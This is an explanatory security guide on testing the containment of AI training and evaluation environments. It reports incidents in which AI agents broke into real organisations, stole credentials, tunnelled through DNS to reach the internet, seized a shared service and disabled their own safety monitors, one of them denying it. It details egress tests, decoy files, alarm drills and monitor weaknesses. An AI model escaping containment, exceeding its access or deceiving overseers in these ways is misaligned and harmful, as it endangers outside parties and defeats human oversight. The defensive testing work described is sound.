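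These breaches happened because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, misunderstood each other and misconfigured the test machines. The machines had live internet access, but the model was told in its instructions that it had none. The earliest breach happened in April, and neither company noticed until Anthropic began its review on 23 July.

In four of the runs, the model attacked the same organisation, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, a model published a malicious Python package that ran on 15 outside systems. One of these belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used. In the sixth run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's online application. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had detected anything.

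Anthropic later found that the first search had missed a set of runs with internet access, including a fourth breach from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Irregular's mistake also affected OpenAI, another customer. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target.

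Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Suppose it had reviewed one run in ten. The chance that the sample included any of the six harmful runs would have been:

1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 0.47, or 47%

Trying to open a web page from each test machine beforehand would have taken seconds and probably have exposed the mistake. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration itself. It now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

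### Five tests and what each one needs

A test of the boundary looks like an attack, and on a supplier's systems it may be illegal. The example company starts with written permission that lists the machines, dates and methods and names one person who can stop the test at any time. It also gets permission from suppliers for anything that touches their systems.

| Test | Who else must agree | Safeguard | Pass | Fail |
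|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections outward | Owners of the jobs and services involved | Testers send only random text, to a server the company owns | Nothing arrives, and the logs contain every attempt | Anything arrives, or an attempt leaves no trace |
| Access from an office laptop | Head of office IT | The tester stops at the first system that should have been out of reach | The firewall refuses, and the security team asks about the laptop | A connection opens, or nobody asks |
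| Marked files | Person responsible for the weights | The files contain no real data | The transfer stops, and the alarm names the right job | The whole file gets out, or no alarm goes off |
| Alarms and the people who answer them | A senior executive and the personnel department | An observer who knows about the drill can call it off | The job stops in time | Someone answers, but the job keeps running |
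| Recovery from backup | Data owners and key administrators | Engineers restore to spare machines, never over live data | Training resumes without help from corporate IT | A key, file or login is missing |

The outward test comes first because it is quick and harmless, and because the marked files should not go into an environment with unknown openings. The recovery test comes last because it needs the most people and machines, but the quarterly test restore should have succeeded before any test begins.

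### Trying every way out

The outward test has to run inside an ordinary job, under its usual account, because the rules may differ between jobs. In OpenAI's research environment, for example, the network settings varied with the dataset and the type of work, so a test from an administrator's machine would have revealed little about the jobs' settings.

A script at the example company tries six routes from each of the five zones, including ordinary web requests, name lookups and requests for the package mirror to fetch a page on its behalf. It also tries the 15 connections between zones that the firewall should block. With a 30-second wait for each, the 45 attempts take about 23 minutes.

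An incident at OpenAI on 20 September shows why the script should wait that long. The agent in a training run was not supposed to have live internet access, and a proxy, a server that relays web requests, blocked its direct attempt to connect. But the environment could still use the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns internet names into numerical addresses by passing questions from server to server. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes how the agent hid questions to a public chatbot in these lookups. Its early attempts timed out or returned an error, but it got an answer after raising the waiting time from 6 seconds to 19.

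A tester who gave up after six seconds might have recorded that route as closed. The example company therefore puts a different random word in each attempt, and an engineer checks whether any of these words reached the company's outside server, regardless of the error message the script received. The engineer also runs the script from an office laptop, where the web requests and lookups should succeed. If they fail there too, the script is broken, and its failed attempts from the separated environment don't show that the routes are closed.

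### Starting from an office laptop

For the second test, the company gives a tester a clerk's laptop and account for a week. The tester tries to connect to the weights storage, the key service, the gateway and the backup system. The firewall should refuse every connection, and the security team should contact the clerk's department within a day to ask about the attempts.

The tester then repeats the test with a corporate administrator's account, because a test with a clerk's account can't show whether the separate login system keeps out someone who controls the corporate directory. If the tester can reset a researcher's password through a corporate mailbox, the separate login system has failed, even if every firewall rule is correct.

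### Taking out marked files

An exfiltration test is an authorised attempt to move harmless, marked data out of an environment to see whether anything stops it or anyone notices. The example company makes its test files from random numbers, which are about as hard to compress as real weights, and puts a unique string in each file.

Suppose the company limits all outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second. A 1 GB file should then take more than two hours to send. If it arrives outside in eight seconds, the tester has found a route without the limit. The tester also splits a file across several routes to check that the limit covers their total. Another file is sent in small pieces over several days to see whether the alarm responds only to sudden peaks.

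One marked file stays beside the real weights as a decoy, with a plausible name and the same size, 140 GB. Only scheduled backups have a reason to read it, and the security team can list those in advance, so any other attempt to read it should raise an alarm.

### How OpenAI handled its warnings

OpenAI had several warnings before it contained the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In late May, a team saw an agent using a shared software service as a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that something in the research environment was scanning for open connections. Responders traced the scan to a cybersecurity evaluation and saw that the agents were using the service to exchange messages and get further into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

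The service crashed on 4 July. After an alert the next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it with some of the holes closed and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or how much it mattered. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service had failed, but agents got to a public website 35 hours later. Retesting a repair only with the methods that worked before can therefore make it look secure when it isn't.

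On 19 July, the monitoring tool flagged unusual requests from accounts linked to the service. OpenAI stopped the evaluations and had begun to contain the agents by the next day, 23 days after the June alert. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on 16 July.

Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, calls this negligence. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), he objects that the security team knew agents were exploiting the service but did not add enough monitoring to catch the next attempt. His objection is hard to dismiss, even allowing for hindsight, because the July alert concerned the same service as the June one. In the same article, Jessica Hebenstreit, another security specialist, complains that OpenAI gives other organisations little practical advice.

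California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet tested the allegations.

Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson of Bloomberg that many security professionals would see Anthropic's mistake as "sloppy", since firms that test dangerous tools are expected to make sure their sealed environments work. In the same article, Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, points out that Anthropic found the breaches because it looked for them, and that nobody knows how common such attacks are. The US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic how often models used inside the company had acted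 outside their permitted environment, and complains that its reply did not address the question (Casar, 2026).

### OpenAI's testing programme and its first failure

In August, OpenAI announced that its own models would regularly attack its research environments to test their security, and that it aims to make these attacks continuous. It is adding decoys and automatic probes that check whether its controls still work. It is also building a tool that can halt every evaluation of a given type at once. Staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. OpenAI says its new monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

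The September incident was an early test of these plans. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped. It continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

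At the example company, the same delays would add up to about 168 minutes. With the limit of 1 megabit per second, an intruder could take 1.26 GB in that time, or 3.5% of the compressed weights. Without the limit, the intruder could take all of the compressed weights over an ordinary office connection in five minutes, before the alert went off.

OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it checked the repair. It also added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the September escape.

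### Drills for the people on call

The example company runs its first alarm drill at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. A test job opens the decoy weights file, and an observer records when the alarm goes off, when someone answers, when they decide what to do and when the job stops. The observer takes the stop time from the scheduler's log, because the person on call may believe that a command worked when it didn't.

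Suppose that in a drill the alarm goes off after two minutes and the engineer on call answers after six, but then spends 50 minutes trying to reach a manager for permission to stop the job. The company fails the drill, although the alarm worked and the engineer did nothing wrong. It then gives whoever is on call written authority to stop any job. IANS similarly recommends deciding in advance which kinds of agent behaviour count as an incident and how staff should respond to each.

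In the next drill, the observer tells staff not to respond, and the system should stop the test job by itself after a set time. A third drill imitates OpenAI's problem in June and July by sending two weak warnings about the same server, a week apart, to different people. If the second person doesn't find the first person's notes, the company needs a better record of past alerts. Reports on the drills describe the shift and the procedure without naming individuals, because staff who fear blame may hide slow responses.

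### Recovering from backup

The quarterly test restores one 4 GB file, which can establish that the keys work but not how long a full recovery would take. If the backup system reads 200 MB per second, the file takes 20 seconds. The full 200 TB would take:

200,000,000 MB ÷ 200 MB per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

The company might decide it can wait that long for the public data but not for the weights and customer records, and so restore the weights and records first.

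Once a year, engineers disconnect spare machines from corporate IT and rebuild a small version of the environment on them. They recover the root key from two of its five holders, restore the latest checkpoint and train for a few hundred steps. The results should closely match the original run's. If the spare machines need the corporate directory, the company has found a hidden link that an intruder could have used.

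The engineers also use an ordinary administrator's account to try to delete a marked backup, and the backup system should block the deletion. They change every key during the recovery, because a backup can contain something an intruder left behind. In OpenAI's July incident, agents running a different model found signing-key material and code that earlier agents had left in a cache, and used them to regain administrator control.

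### How often to repeat the tests

As with the audit's account reviews, a fault that appears at a random time stays open on average for half the interval between tests, which is 45 days for quarterly tests and half a day for daily ones. Four such faults a year would leave the environment open for a total of 180 days with quarterly testing and two days with daily testing, counting each fault separately. Repair time adds to both totals.

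Frequent tests also catch faults that disappear before anyone looks. An engineer might open the firewall for a week and then close it again:

| Time between tests | Average time a lasting fault stays open | Chance of catching a fault that lasts one week |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 8% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 23% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 100% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 100% |

These figures assume that the test always detects the fault. If each test has only a random 50% chance of detecting it, the average rises to 135 days for quarterly tests and a day and a half for daily ones. Repetition doesn't help if the script doesn't test the faulty route. A daily test that left out name lookups could have run for years without finding the gap that OpenAI's agent used.

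Half a day is still far longer than a thief needs, so daily testing does not replace the limit on outgoing data. The example company runs the outward script every night, after each firewall change, and before any evaluation in which a model can run code. It repeats the laptop test and the marked-file test every quarter. A monthly alarm drill gives the people on call enough practice without wearing them out.

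### Letting AI attack the boundary

A script repeats attacks that someone has already thought of, while an AI agent can read the configuration, notice an unusual service and combine several small weaknesses. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described using the company's strongest models to attack its strengthened containment. The agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. A script would probably have missed at least some of these.

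Developers can also use AI to test defenses with an attacker that resembles the real threat. Anthropic wants the model due for evaluation to attack the test environment before its evaluation begins.

The main danger in testing whether an agent can escape its environment is that it does. Anthropic advises its partners to run such tests without internet access and under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment, and to instruct the agent to stop and report any escape. The agent's limits should be written as orders, such as "do not access the internet". Telling the agent that there is no internet access may be false, as it was in Irregular's tests, and can lead it to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

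An agent with access to the alarms may also weaken them. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes two cases from October in which agents were doing routine coding work. One agent was told not to send chat messages and took this as permission to switch off alerts to the security team. The other removed its own monitor while copying code, then denied it.

Using a second AI to monitor the first is only a partial safeguard. When Anthropic tested new monitors on records of its earlier incidents, they missed the one involving a malicious Python package because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Simple rules, such as an alarm on any traffic to an unlisted address, trigger regardless of the model's reasoning.

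The example company has an AI agent attack a copy of the environment every quarter and before it trains a more capable model. The copy contains random numbers instead of weights, has its own keys and sits behind a firewall that the agent cannot change. Afterwards, engineers erase the copy and keep the agent's records out of the training data so no later model learns the escape routes from them. As with any penetration test, a clean result is weak evidence that the environment is secure. If the agent reports a way out, an engineer repeats the steps by hand, repairs the fault and adds the route to the nightly script.
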